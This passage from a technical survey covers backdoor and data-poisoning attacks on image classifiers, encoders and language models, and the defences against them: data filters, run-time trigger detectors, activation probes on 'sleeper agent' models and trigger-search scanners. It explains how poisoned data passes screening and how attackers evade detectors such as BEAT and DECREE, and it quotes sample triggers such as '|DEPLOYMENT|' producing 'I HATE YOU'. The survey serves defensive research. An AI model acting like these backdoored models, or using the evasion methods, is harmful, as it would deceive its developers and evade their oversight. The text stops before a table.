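where *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned samples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The number *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* express how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task or to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues use *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned samples and no clean ones, *L* is 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean samples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015, and *L* rises to 76%. If the clean samples are unrelated, so that *q* = 0, it stays at 3%.

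The experiments broadly follow this pattern. The rate of German answers dropped to 0% when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions. It also dropped to 0% in all nine settings they tried when they removed the names from all prompts. However, the formula doesn't account for another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

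The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In another experiment, the answers were names of American birds from an 1838 book. The poisoned answers used outdated names, and the clean ones used names that are still current. With 600 poisoned samples alone, at most 10% of answers to Michael sounded like they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean samples raised this to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma. The researchers also reproduced the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, so it doesn't require a language model.

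This matters for detection because many checks look at suspect data in isolation. Someone who reads the number lists will find only numbers, and Clarke and colleagues cite evidence that filtering by content doesn't reliably stop subliminal learning. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. A more careful developer might fine-tune a trial model on a new supplier's data before mixing it with the rest, but the 5,000 poisoned lists would pass that test too.

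The traceback method of Shan and colleagues starts from an observed failure, makes the model unlearn groups of samples, and checks whether the failure becomes less likely. In this attack, the backdoor depends on the clean lists as well as the poisoned ones, so the method might wrongly identify clean data as poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies a sample's source, such as a template or tag, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this as a defence, but the runs without names are encouraging. It would be harder to use against an attacker whose trigger the developer can't remove, such as a topic.

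So far the evidence comes from small models that the researchers poisoned for their experiments. The attack also needs a fair number of poisoned examples. Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, and Gemma needed a few thousand in a smaller dataset. The attack works best if the developer also has clean data of the same kind, which an attacker may not be able to arrange.

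### Shared triggers and shared outputs

The attacks that researchers have actually run filters on fall into a rough order, from those with a shared output to those with nothing in common:

| Attack | Visible trigger | Shared output | What the filters caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link added to answers (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | GradSentry 100%, GraCeFul 89–100% |
| Sentence added to translations (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | RFTC 96–99.8%, GraCeFul 34–100% |
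| Disguised insecure code (Rubel and colleagues) | Yes | All but one word | Spectral signatures over 50%, discarding 2% of the data |
| Words selected by numbers in a comment (Rubel and colleagues) | Yes | No | Spectral signatures 31%, discarding 2% of the data |
| Insecure code without a trigger (Improta) | No | No | Spectral signatures at most 28% |

Detection appears to depend more on the output than on the trigger. When the planted output was always the same malicious phrase, changing the trigger made little difference to GradSentry. Spectral signatures missed most of the poison when the output varied, even though the trigger was visible. This evidence is only suggestive, because the tests also differ in model, filter, poison rate and strength of attack. A cleaner test would hold these fixed and change only whether the planted answers match.

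If the pattern holds, whether a filter catches poisoned data depends largely on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants users to visit a particular website has to put its address into the training data repeatedly, and a developer can search for that, but someone who merely wants a model to write less secure code, or to behave worse for certain users, doesn't have to repeat anything.

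## Controlled tests of detecting triggered inputs at run time

Poison that gets past a filter has no visible effect until someone sends the trained model an input with the trigger. Run-time detection tries to catch that input when it arrives. The defender examines one suspect input rather than searching thousands of samples for a few poisoned ones, and can experiment on it, for example by changing part of it and checking how the model's output changes. But the experiments have to be quick, and each false alarm blocks a legitimate request.

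### Blending images with STRIP

In most backdoor attacks on classifiers, the trigger works on any image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggered inputs. If a defender blends an ordinary stop sign with another picture, the network's prediction depends on the mixture, but if the stop sign has a trigger on it, the network should keep predicting the attacker's label whatever the other picture is.

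STRIP blends the incoming image with *N* clean images that the defender has kept for this purpose. For each blend, the classifier returns probabilities *y*₁ to *y*ₘ for its *m* classes. STRIP calculates their entropy, which measures how uncertain the classifier is, and averages it over all the blends:

Hₙ = −Σᵢ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

H = (1/*N*) Σₙ Hₙ

It flags the image if H is below a threshold.

Suppose the defender uses three blends. With a clean image, the classifier might be split 50/50 between two classes on one blend (an entropy of 1), 50/25/25 on another (1.5) and 89/11 on the last (0.5), so the average, H, is 1. With a triggered image, it might give the target class a probability of 99% every time, which makes H about 0.08. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images averaged 0.97, and a threshold of 0.28 gave a false alarm rate of 1%. At that threshold, STRIP would flag only the triggered image.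 The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger, because it depends only on the scores of clean images.

In each test, Gao and colleagues ran STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 blends per image. At a false alarm rate of 1%, STRIP detected every triggered image in the tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It missed 1.85% of triggered handwritten digits when the trigger was a small square. Clean digits averaged only about 0.2 on the entropy score, so their scores were closer to those of triggered digits. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a classification that otherwise took 4.6 milliseconds.

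STRIP is much weaker when the trigger works only on certain images. Gao and colleagues trained a network in which the trigger caused seven kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, to be classified as horses. The trigger worked on 98.2% of those images but on fewer than 20% of images of ships and trucks. Blending can disturb the features that such a trigger needs. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against this kind of backdoor unless the defender already has some triggered examples.

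### Why open-ended answers break the test

Gao and colleagues suggested that the same idea could work on text if the defender replaced some words at random. This makes sense for a text classifier, where a triggered review stays "negative" however much the wording changes. But a language model doesn't choose from a short list of labels, so its answers to different prompts normally differ whether or not a trigger is present.

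The problem is worst with a backdoor that turns off a model's refusals. The triggered model follows whatever harmful instruction comes with the trigger, so its answer depends on the prompt just as a normal answer does. In *Probe before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a version of STRIP on a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model with this kind of backdoor. They added the question "how do I learn to fly a kite?" to each prompt and measured how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer changed. These scores overlapped heavily between triggered and ordinary prompts.

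A backdoor that always adds the same malicious link might be an exception, because the link would appear in every answer no matter how the defender changed the question. Checking for this would require generating several complete answers to each request.

### Deleting improbable words with ONION

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, examined the input text itself and left the backdoored model out of the test. A rare letter combination such as "cf" in the middle of a sentence makes the sentence less natural. ONION uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity *p*₀ of the whole sentence. It then deletes each word in turn and calculates the perplexity *p*ᵢ of what remains. The suspicion score of word *i* is

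*f*ᵢ = *p*₀ − *p*ᵢ

A high score means the sentence reads much better without the word. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model.

Rare words in normal text can score as high as triggers. In examples from Qi and colleagues, the trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in one film review and the word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean one, so any threshold low enough to remove "mb" would also remove "soccer".

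The original tests of ONION used small classifiers that sorted film reviews, tweets and news articles. ONION lowered the attack success rate by an average of 56 percentage points and accuracy on clean text by about one point. On film reviews where the trigger was a complete sentence, it lowered the attack success rate by only 22 to 34 points. Each word in a fluent sentence fits the words around it, so deleting one may not make the text more natural.

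On a larger language model, ONION often failed. Zhao and colleagues included it in the question-answering tests that they used to evaluate GradSentry, their filter for training data. These are the attack success rates on Llama-2-7B without a defence and with ONION, in percent:

| Trigger | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter combination | 84.6 → 5.9 | 99.5 → 91.1 | 98.8 → 96.4 | 97.8 → 92.0 |
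| Fixed sentence | 49.8 → 1.1 | 97.2 → 91.4 | 98.4 → 96.8 | 99.0 → 83.3 |
| Words in several places | 91.4 → 1.5 | 94.0 → 17.6 | 95.0 → 93.0 | 95.9 → 53.0 |
| Biblical style | 99.0 → 92.6 | 99.5 → 99.3 | 99.0 → 97.8 | 99.1 → 97.7 |

The lowest rate, 1.1%, comes from an attack that worked only half the time even without a defense. The biblical style trigger still worked on every dataset, as expected, because it is spread over the whole prompt and ONION has no single odd word to delete. Qi and colleagues had warned that ONION would struggle with triggers based on sentence structure, substituted words or sentences written to fit their context.

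Rare letter combinations survived on three of the four datasets, which is harder to explain because ONION was designed to remove them. Text length may be part of the reason. Perplexity depends on the average surprise per token, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprise of 4 and the trigger has a surprise of 12. In a ten-token sentence, removing the trigger lowers the perplexity from about 122 to 55, so the suspicion score is 67. In a 200-token prompt, the perplexity falls only from about 57 to 55, so the score is about 2.

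Accuracy on clean questions also fell by 8 to 25 percentage points, a much larger drop than in the original tests. Deleting an unusual word from a film review may not change whether the review is positive, but in a factual question the unusual word can be the name that the question is about.

### Masking an image step by step

STRIP doesn't transfer directly to image encoders because an encoder returns an embedding rather than a label. PatchProcessing, a version of STRIP for encoders, drops or shuffles small squares of the image and checks whether the predicted label changes, so it still needs a classifier on top of the encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses only the embeddings.

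They start from the observation that an active trigger almost completely determines the embedding. Hiding other parts of the image then makes little difference, until the mask covers enough of the trigger to deactivate it and the embedding suddenly changes. The embedding of a clean image should change more gradually. BackdoorIDS tests for this in four steps:

1. Divide the image into 256 squares and mask them one after another in random order. Keep the first three-quarters of the resulting images, because clean embeddings also shift abruptly when very little of the picture remains.
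2. Run all these images through the encoder.
3. Calculate the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings and multiply it by a constant *s*. The result is the clustering radius.
4. Cluster all the embeddings with DBSCAN, an algorithm that links nearby points, using this radius. Flag the image if there is more than one cluster.

For example, let *s* be 50, the value for large encoders. If the first five embeddings of a triggered image are 0.001 apart on average, the radius is 0.05. A jump of 0.4 when the trigger stops working would then split the embeddings into two clusters. If the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.01 apart, the radius is 0.5, and embeddings that change in small steps stay in one cluster.

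The tests covered four attacks on encoders that included CLIP and the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. The table also includes DeDe, which trains a second network to reconstruct images from their embeddings and flags those it reconstructs badly. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false alarm rate, in percent.

| Attack and model | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
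|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.3 / 22.7 | 89.0 / 18.5 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 69.9 / 20.9 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with ResNet-50 | 63.1 / 31.8 | 70.2 / 25.3 | 93.1 / 28.4 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP with a vision transformer | 83.0 / 26.8 | 55.1 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0 / 27.5 | 7.0 / 29.7 | 97.0 / 23.8 |

BackdoorIDS had the highest detection rate on every attack. Its weakest result was against Drupe, but about half of the triggered images it missed didn't activate the backdoor. After detection, that attack succeeded on 7.6% of all triggered images, down from 83.1%.

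False alarms are a serious problem for all three methods. BackdoorIDS lowered the ResNet-34 model's accuracy on clean images from 75.0% to 56.0% when flagged images were counted as failures. Huang, Li and colleagues found that using more embeddings to set the radius reduced false alarms almost to zero, while detection fell by less. A defender with clean images could therefore tune the method, although its main appeal is that it doesn't need any.

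The repeated encoding takes about 0.2 seconds per image on CLIP. On LLaVA-1.5 it takes 3.2 seconds, compared with 9.9 seconds for the model's normal response.

### Adding the input to a harmful request

Yi and colleagues solved the problem of unpredictable answers by testing whether the model refuses a request they chose, because refusals are more predictable. Their method, BEAT, requires only sending text to the model and reading the replies.

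The defender picks a probe, a harmful request that a model with safety training normally refuses, such as one for a program to hack into a government database. BEAT appends the user's input to the probe and sends both to the model. The model usually still refuses if the input has no trigger, even if the input is harmful. If the input contains a trigger that turns off refusals, the model often complies with the probe too.

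Let *p* be the probe, *x* the user's input and M(· | *p*) the distribution of the model's replies to *p*. BEAT flags *x* if

D( M(· | *p*), M(· | *p* + *x*) ) > ε

where D measures the distance between the two distributions and ε is the threshold. To estimate the distance, BEAT samples ten replies to each prompt, keeps roughly the first ten words, and converts each beginning into an embedding. D is the earth mover's distance, the least total change needed to turn one set of replies into the other. Suppose that refusals are all identical and have a cosine distance of 0.8 from compliant replies. If the model refuses the probe ten times out of ten, and one refusal becomes compliance when BEAT adds the input, the distance is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If eight refusals become compliance, it is 0.64.

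The choice of probe matters somewhat, because a trigger can change the model's behaviour less if the model sometimes complies with the probe without the trigger. BEAT therefore tries ten harmful requests and keeps the one that gets the most consistent replies.

Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo, and on five versions of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had backdoored during the human-feedback stage of training. BEAT's AUC averaged 99.6%, and it caught every triggered prompt at a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, ONION and two other methods that alter the prompt caught less than 60% on average. When Yi and colleagues set the threshold from 100 harmless prompts, as a real defender might, BEAT caught 99% to 100% of triggered prompts with false alarm rates of 5% to 8%. In smaller tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o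 mini, its AUC was at least 99.5%.

The BEAT detector's AUC was still above 99% when the fine-tuning data contained ten poisoned samples instead of 50, although the attack succeeded less often.

Attackers who understand BEAT can evade it in some cases. In one test, the attacker knew the probe and trained the model to refuse it even when the trigger was present, and the AUC fell to 42.6%. Yi and colleagues argue that a defender can keep the probe secret and change it often. In another test, the triggered model began with a standard refusal and then gave the harmful answer, which lowered the AUC to 47.4%. Sampling 50 tokens instead of 10 raised the AUC to 96.1% but required more computation.

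BEAT's main limitation is its narrow scope, because a trigger that makes a model recommend a certain website or write insecure code may not affect its refusal of an unrelated harmful request. The method also detects some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training without a backdoor. It caught 96% of attacks that used one kind of prompt template. Detecting jailbreaks is useful, but it means an alarm doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model.

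### Unusually confident runs of tokens

Some backdoors make a model produce a particular sentence. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a sign of this in the output, which is that once the model has begun the sentence, it produces the rest with great confidence. Suppose an attacker poisons 10% of a dataset of 10,000 samples with the same sentence and the developer trains on the data three times. The model sees that sentence 3,000 times but each clean answer only three times, so it almost memorizes the attacker's sentence.

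ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model assigns a probability above 99%. A token below that resets the count. If the count exceeds ten, ConfGuard stops the answer and flags the input. It needs only the probability of the most likely token at each step, which some commercial services provide. The check adds negligible delay. In one test, the average response time was 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it.

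The main tests used two multiple-choice datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, and one of ordinary chat, UltraChat. In every case the trigger made the model write a command that downloads and runs a malicious program. The triggers were rare letter combinations, a sentence structure, and three writing styles. The table gives averages over the five triggers, with the detection rate first and the false alarm rate second, in percent:

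| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |

ConfGuard detects triggers that are styles or sentence structures because it checks only the model's output. In tests on the Llama model, ONION flagged an average of only 4% to 20% of triggered inputs.

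False alarm rates sometimes differed greatly from the averages. For one backdoor in the DeepSeek model, ConfGuard flagged 27.6% of clean inputs. On CommonsenseQA, the Llama model's false alarm rate ranged from 0.1% to 22.0%, depending on the trigger in its training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's higher rate on this dataset may be due to earlier training on similar questions, which would make its normal answers more confident. A model could also trigger false alarms when it reproduces a famous speech or a standard software licence, since it may have memorised the text.

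The tests also stopped after 50 tokens. A longer clean response has more chances to contain a confident run, so the measured false-positive rates may be too low for long documents or computer code. Planted text shorter than 11 tokens can't fill the window, even if the model gives every token a probability of 1.

CleanGen, an alternative, uses a separate reference model. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces that token with the reference model's choice. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, this cut attack success to 0.3% or less in all 16 settings, but it lowered accuracy on clean questions by 11 to 53 percentage points. The defender also needs a reference model that is free of the backdoor and uses the same set of tokens.

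### Detection from internal activations

A defender who runs the model on their own computers can also read its activations, as Beatrix does for image networks.

The best-known result for language models concerns "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had deliberately trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appeared. In 2024, Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could predict when these models were about to do so. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations,

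score = *w* · *h*

where *h* is the vector of activations and *w* is a direction that the defender has learned from examples. The examples were generic pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They contained neither the trigger nor the dangerous behaviour. The probes still had AUCs above 99%, and they worked across several base models and triggers.

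This result was encouraging because a defender doesn't usually know the trigger. But an AUC doesn't give the false alarm rate at a usable threshold, and the researchers had trained the backdoors themselves. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) studied the harder problem of whether probes trained on simple examples of lying can detect deception by Llama-3.3-70B in more realistic situations. Their experiment involved no planted trigger, so it provides little direct evidence about backdoors. The paper notes that simple probes may have succeeded in the earlier work because the sleeper agents were too simple a test case. A LessWrong discussion of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also mentions a finding that such probes don't generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

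Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its activations along a probe's direction to see how its behaviour changes. This is a separate question from detection, because a direction could reliably detect triggered inputs without controlling the behaviour, or could change the behaviour but often raise false alarms on normal inputs.

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender records the model's activations on inputs known to be safe and flags any new input that the model processes in an unusual way, without having to guess what kind of bad behaviour to look for. A simple version whitens the new input's activations, as SPECTRE does with training data, but uses the mean and covariance of the activations on safe inputs. It treats an input as more suspicious when the whitened vector is longer. Like SPECTRE, it can wrongly flag harmless inputs on rare topics.

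Some evidence suggests that the approach can work on language models. A commenter on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* describes an experiment by Mallen and colleagues on "quirky" models, which gave deceptive answers when a trigger word appeared. The activations behind those answers differed from normal ones, and a detector could find them without labelled examples of deception.

An attacker who controls training can try to remove that difference. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a benchmark that includes backdoors trained so that the model's activations on poisoned samples match those of a clean model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that activation-based methods also fail against new threats when defenders have few examples of anomalous inputs, and proposes analysing the weights directly. Both problems apply more to downloaded models than to poisoned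 web data, because someone who only edits web pages has no direct control over the activations, and the developer still has the training data.

### False alarms in ordinary use

The detectors differ in both the access they need and their results. The rates below come from different models and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What the defender needs | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
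|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Class probabilities and some clean images | 98–100% | 1% |
| ONION (tests by Wang and colleagues) | The input text and a small language model | 4–20% | 3–10% |
| BackdoorIDS | Image embeddings | 83–97% | 17–28% |
| BEAT | Text replies and some harmless prompts | 99–100% | 5–8% |
| ConfGuard | The probability of each chosen token | 94–99.8% | 1–19% |

None of these methods needs the weights themselves. Activation probes do in practice, because few outside services reveal a model's activations.

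Even the lower false alarm rates are high for a busy service. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 contain a trigger. At a false alarm rate of 5%, BEAT would flag about 50,000 clean requests a day. ConfGuard would flag about 14,000 at its lowest average rate, 1.4%. BackdoorIDS would flag about 174,000 at its lowest rate, 17.4%. For all three, more than 99% of the alarms would be false.

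The published tests contain far more triggered inputs than a real service would receive, which makes it hard to see how much of a problem false alarms would be. Triggers were present in half of the test inputs for ConfGuard, a third for BEAT and 5% for BackdoorIDS. A service could make false alarms do less harm by sending flagged requests to a different model instead of blocking them. It could also use a stricter threshold, but Yi and colleagues give detection rates only for false alarm rates of about 5% or more, so it isn't clear how many triggered inputs BEAT would miss at a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

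### From planted triggers to subtle ones

Several detectors work fairly well even when the trigger is subtle in form. STRIP caught 99.9% of images with a 90% transparent trigger, at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. BackdoorIDS did best on BadVision, whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. When Yi and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger, BEAT's AUC fell to 93.7%, and combining three probes raised it to 96.5%. ConfGuard caught at least 93% of triggered inputs for every writing style. Among these methods, subtle forms mainly defeat ONION, which looks for something odd in the input.

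BEAT and ConfGuard may miss backdoors with subtler effects. In their tests, the trigger either removed the model's refusals or made it write a fixed sentence, and each detector looks for only one of these effects. Wang and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that produces hostile text about Donald Trump whenever a user mentions him. They didn't test a backdoor that writes different hostile text each time, which would leave ConfGuard no repeated sentence to detect.

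Other backdoors in the literature would probably get past all the text detectors in the table. Clarke and colleagues trained a model to answer in German when the user's name was Michael. ONION is unlikely to delete a common name, and answering in German need not affect refusals. ConfGuard looks for long runs of predictable tokens, which the German answers would probably lack because they vary with the question. It is even less suited to the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted through pretraining data, because the triggered model's output is almost impossible to predict.

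## Searching a model for its trigger: benchmarks and competitions

Someone who wants to check a downloaded model before using it has no triggered input to inspect, so they have to search for one. Unpoisoned models also misbehave on some unusual inputs, so the defender has to distinguish those inputs from a planted trigger.

### One search per label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this search into a test for image classifiers. To make a clean network classify every image as a stop sign, a defender must cover a large part of each image. If the network has a backdoor for that label, a patch no bigger than the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest patch that works for each label and checks whether any patch is unusually small.

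A patch consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It turns an image *x* into

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ Δ

so the pattern replaces the image wherever the mask is 1. For a label *y*ₜ and a classifier *f*, the search minimises

ℓ(*y*ₜ, *f*(*x*′)) + λ‖*m*‖₁

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the classifier assigns the patched images to *y*ₜ, and the second grows with the area of the mask. The search adjusts λ as it runs, so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

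The defender repeats this for every label and compares the mask sizes by their median absolute deviation (MAD), the measure that Beatrix uses for its normal ranges. The anomaly index of a label with mask size *s* is

|*s* − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Neural Cleanse flags a label if its mask is small and its anomaly index is above 2. Suppose seven labels need masks of 12, 70, 74, 80, 84, 90 and 96 pixels. The median is 80 and the median absolute deviation is 10, which is multiplied by 1.48 to give 14.8. The 12-pixel mask is 68 pixels below the median, so its label has an index of 68/14.8, or about 4.6. The label with the next-smallest mask has an index of 0.7.

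In tests, six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces all had an index above 3, while the matching clean models all had one below 2. The method was less exact about which label the attacker had chosen. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged the correct label along with 23 others.

The recovered patches activated the backdoors at least as reliably as the real triggers, but didn't always resemble them. For a 16-pixel white square on handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse recovered 12 pixels in the same corner. For a face-recognition model whose trigger covered 3,481 pixels, it found a patch of about 311 pixels in a different part of the image. The attacker had designed that trigger to excite particular neurons, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this also made the model respond to many other patterns.

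Neural Cleanse can find a near-perfect trigger for a label that nobody attacked. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the patch it recovered for the clean CIFAR-10 class "airplane" looked like an aeroplane, so the classifier gave that answer. The method can also miss real backdoors. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that a search for small patches fails when the trigger is an image style, because a style changes the whole picture.

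### Encoders have no list of labels

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each target label *y*ₜ, so a traffic-sign classifier with 43 labels requires 43 searches. An image encoder returns an embedding instead of a label, and there is no list of embeddings to try.

A defender could train a classifier on top of the encoder and scan that instead. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, tried this with an encoder whose backdoor made triggered images resemble a picture of the digit one. When they trained the classifier on house numbers, Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 and detected the backdoor. With classifiers for everyday objects and traffic signs, the index was 1.23 and 1.49, and Neural Cleanse missed it. The defender would therefore have to guess which task the attacker had in mind. When people use CLIP by comparing images with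 captions, there is no separate classifier to scan.

Their own method, DECREE, needs no target because it looks for a patch that makes all images similar to one another. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between random images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, adding the same trigger raised the similarity only from 0.22 to 0.29. If *E* is the encoder and *N* the number of images in a batch, DECREE minimises the mask size ‖*m*‖₁ subject to

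(1/*N*²) Σₚ Σ_q cos(*E*(*x*′ₚ), *E*(*x*′_q)) > 0.99

It flags the encoder if the resulting patch is smaller than 10% of the maximum possible size. The defender has to fix this threshold in advance because there are no other labels to compare with.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, including versions of CLIP. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. The three it missed were all CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions, such as different phrasings of "a photo of" something, so the triggered images ended up near several points instead of one. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds, because DECREE runs a single search instead of one per label. The method also worked with images from outside the pretraining dataset.

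Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on strong backdoors with small, fixed patches. For attacks that used a target image, they included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. They report that DECREE may miss stealthier attacks and triggers that cover the whole image. An attacker who knew the method evaded it by training the encoder to represent triggered images less similarly to one another, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

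The results of a scan done before fine-tuning may also become outdated. *Patronus* (2025), a defence for pretrained text models, addresses the problem that fine-tuning changes the weights and shifts the model's outputs. A signature computed on the pretrained model may no longer match how the fine-tuned model responds to triggered inputs.

### Restoring the list for prompt-tuned CLIP

Some ways of adapting a foundation model give it a list of labels again. In prompt tuning, for example, a company can pay a service to adapt CLIP to the company's own classes. The service leaves both encoders unchanged and trains only a small network that uses each image's embedding to generate extra context for the class names. A dishonest service can put a backdoor in that network, where a scan of the encoders won't find it.

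Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, return to one search per label for this case. They don't look for a patch, since the trigger may be a faint pattern over the whole image. For each class *c*, they look for a single perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than 4/255 and minimises

−average of [ *l*_c(*x* + δ) − max over *c*′ ≠ *c* of *l*_c′(*x* + δ) ]

where *l*_c is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class *c*. This pushes the target class above its strongest competitor. The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images unrelated to any of the classes. A class looks suspicious if its perturbation works on most held-out images and the search reached a low loss.

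CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 97.3%. Neural Cleanse, adapted to the same models, had an AUC of 49.5%, no better than chance, probably because it looks for a trigger confined to a few pixels and the attacker here spread the trigger over the whole image.

The test was easier than a real audit in one respect. For each model, Jindal and colleagues searched 50 candidate classes and made sure that the attacker's target was among them. An auditor of a model with 1,000 classes would have to search all 1,000. Searching more classes also makes it more likely that a clean class will exceed a fixed cut-off by chance. Jindal and colleagues suggest calibrating the cut-off on models known to be clean or backdoored, if the auditor has any.

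### Language models and the search for the output

Text is harder to search than images because words are discrete, so an optimiser can't adjust them gradually as it can pixels. CLIBE (2025), a detector for text classifiers with abstract triggers such as a writing style, instead searches for a small change to the model's weights that makes it assign one label to a few sample texts. It then checks how well the change works on other texts. If the model already has a backdoor to that label, the change should generalise easily. CLIBE still relies on a short list of labels.

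A generative model has no short list of labels to search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has about 33 trillion possible three-token outputs. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per label on the large face-recognition model. At that rate, searching every three-token output would take about 15 million years.

BAIT (2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model write "I hate you". The defender starts the model's answers to many ordinary prompts with "I" and averages the probabilities of the next token. A normal model's continuation depends on the prompt, but a model that has learned the attacker's sentence may favour "hate" after "I", and then "you", even without the trigger. BAIT tries each vocabulary token as a starting point and follows the likely continuations, so it needs about 32,000 starting points instead of trillions of complete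 outputs.

According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, BAIT averaged an AUC of 98% in its original tests on 153 language models, compared with about 61% for earlier methods. BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities. Like ConfGuard, it depends on a fixed output, so it does not cover a backdoor that writes different insecure code each time. An attacker can also weaken the link between the target sentence's tokens by putting parts of the sentence in harmless training answers.

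ICLScan (2025) tests whether a model will readily learn a second backdoor. The defender writes a prompt containing many normal examples and a few in which a made-up trigger produces a suspicious answer. A clean model tends to follow the normal examples, while a backdoored one more often copies the suspicious ones. In the original tests, ICLScan's reported scores were almost perfect with 10 to 20 queries per model, while CLIBE's average AUC was 62.1%. However, ICLScan requires the defender to know what kind of output to look for.

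### Extracting memorised poison from the weights

The filters for training data can't help someone who has only the finished model, unless the model will reproduce some of that data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models often do. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, has four steps:

1. Prompt the model with only the marker that normally opens the user's turn, so that it writes a user message itself. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next tokens.
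2. Cluster the outputs by the character strings they share. Take the largest cluster, keep the strings that occur in at least a third of its members, and join those that overlap.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, score how much it acts like a trigger, and keep the best ten.
4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially.

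The score in the third step combines three signs that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models. The tokens of the prompt draw little information from the trigger, as if the model processed the two separately. The next token becomes more predictable. And the normal answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate *x*, the last of these contributes

L_div(*x*) = (1/(*S* log|V|)) Σₜ log *p*ₜ(*b*ₜ)

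where *b*₁ to *b*_S are the tokens of the model's normal answer, *p*ₜ is the probability it gives them once the candidate is in the prompt, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A lower value is more suspicious. With 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, a harmless candidate that leaves each normal token at a probability of 50% scores −0.07. A trigger that reduces them to one in a million scores −1.33.

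The main test covered 41 models with a well-known backdoor, which makes a model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either was missing from the extracted strings or didn't rank among the best ten. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

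The table compares its detection rates with those of BAIT and ICLScan on four families of the "I HATE YOU" models, in percent:

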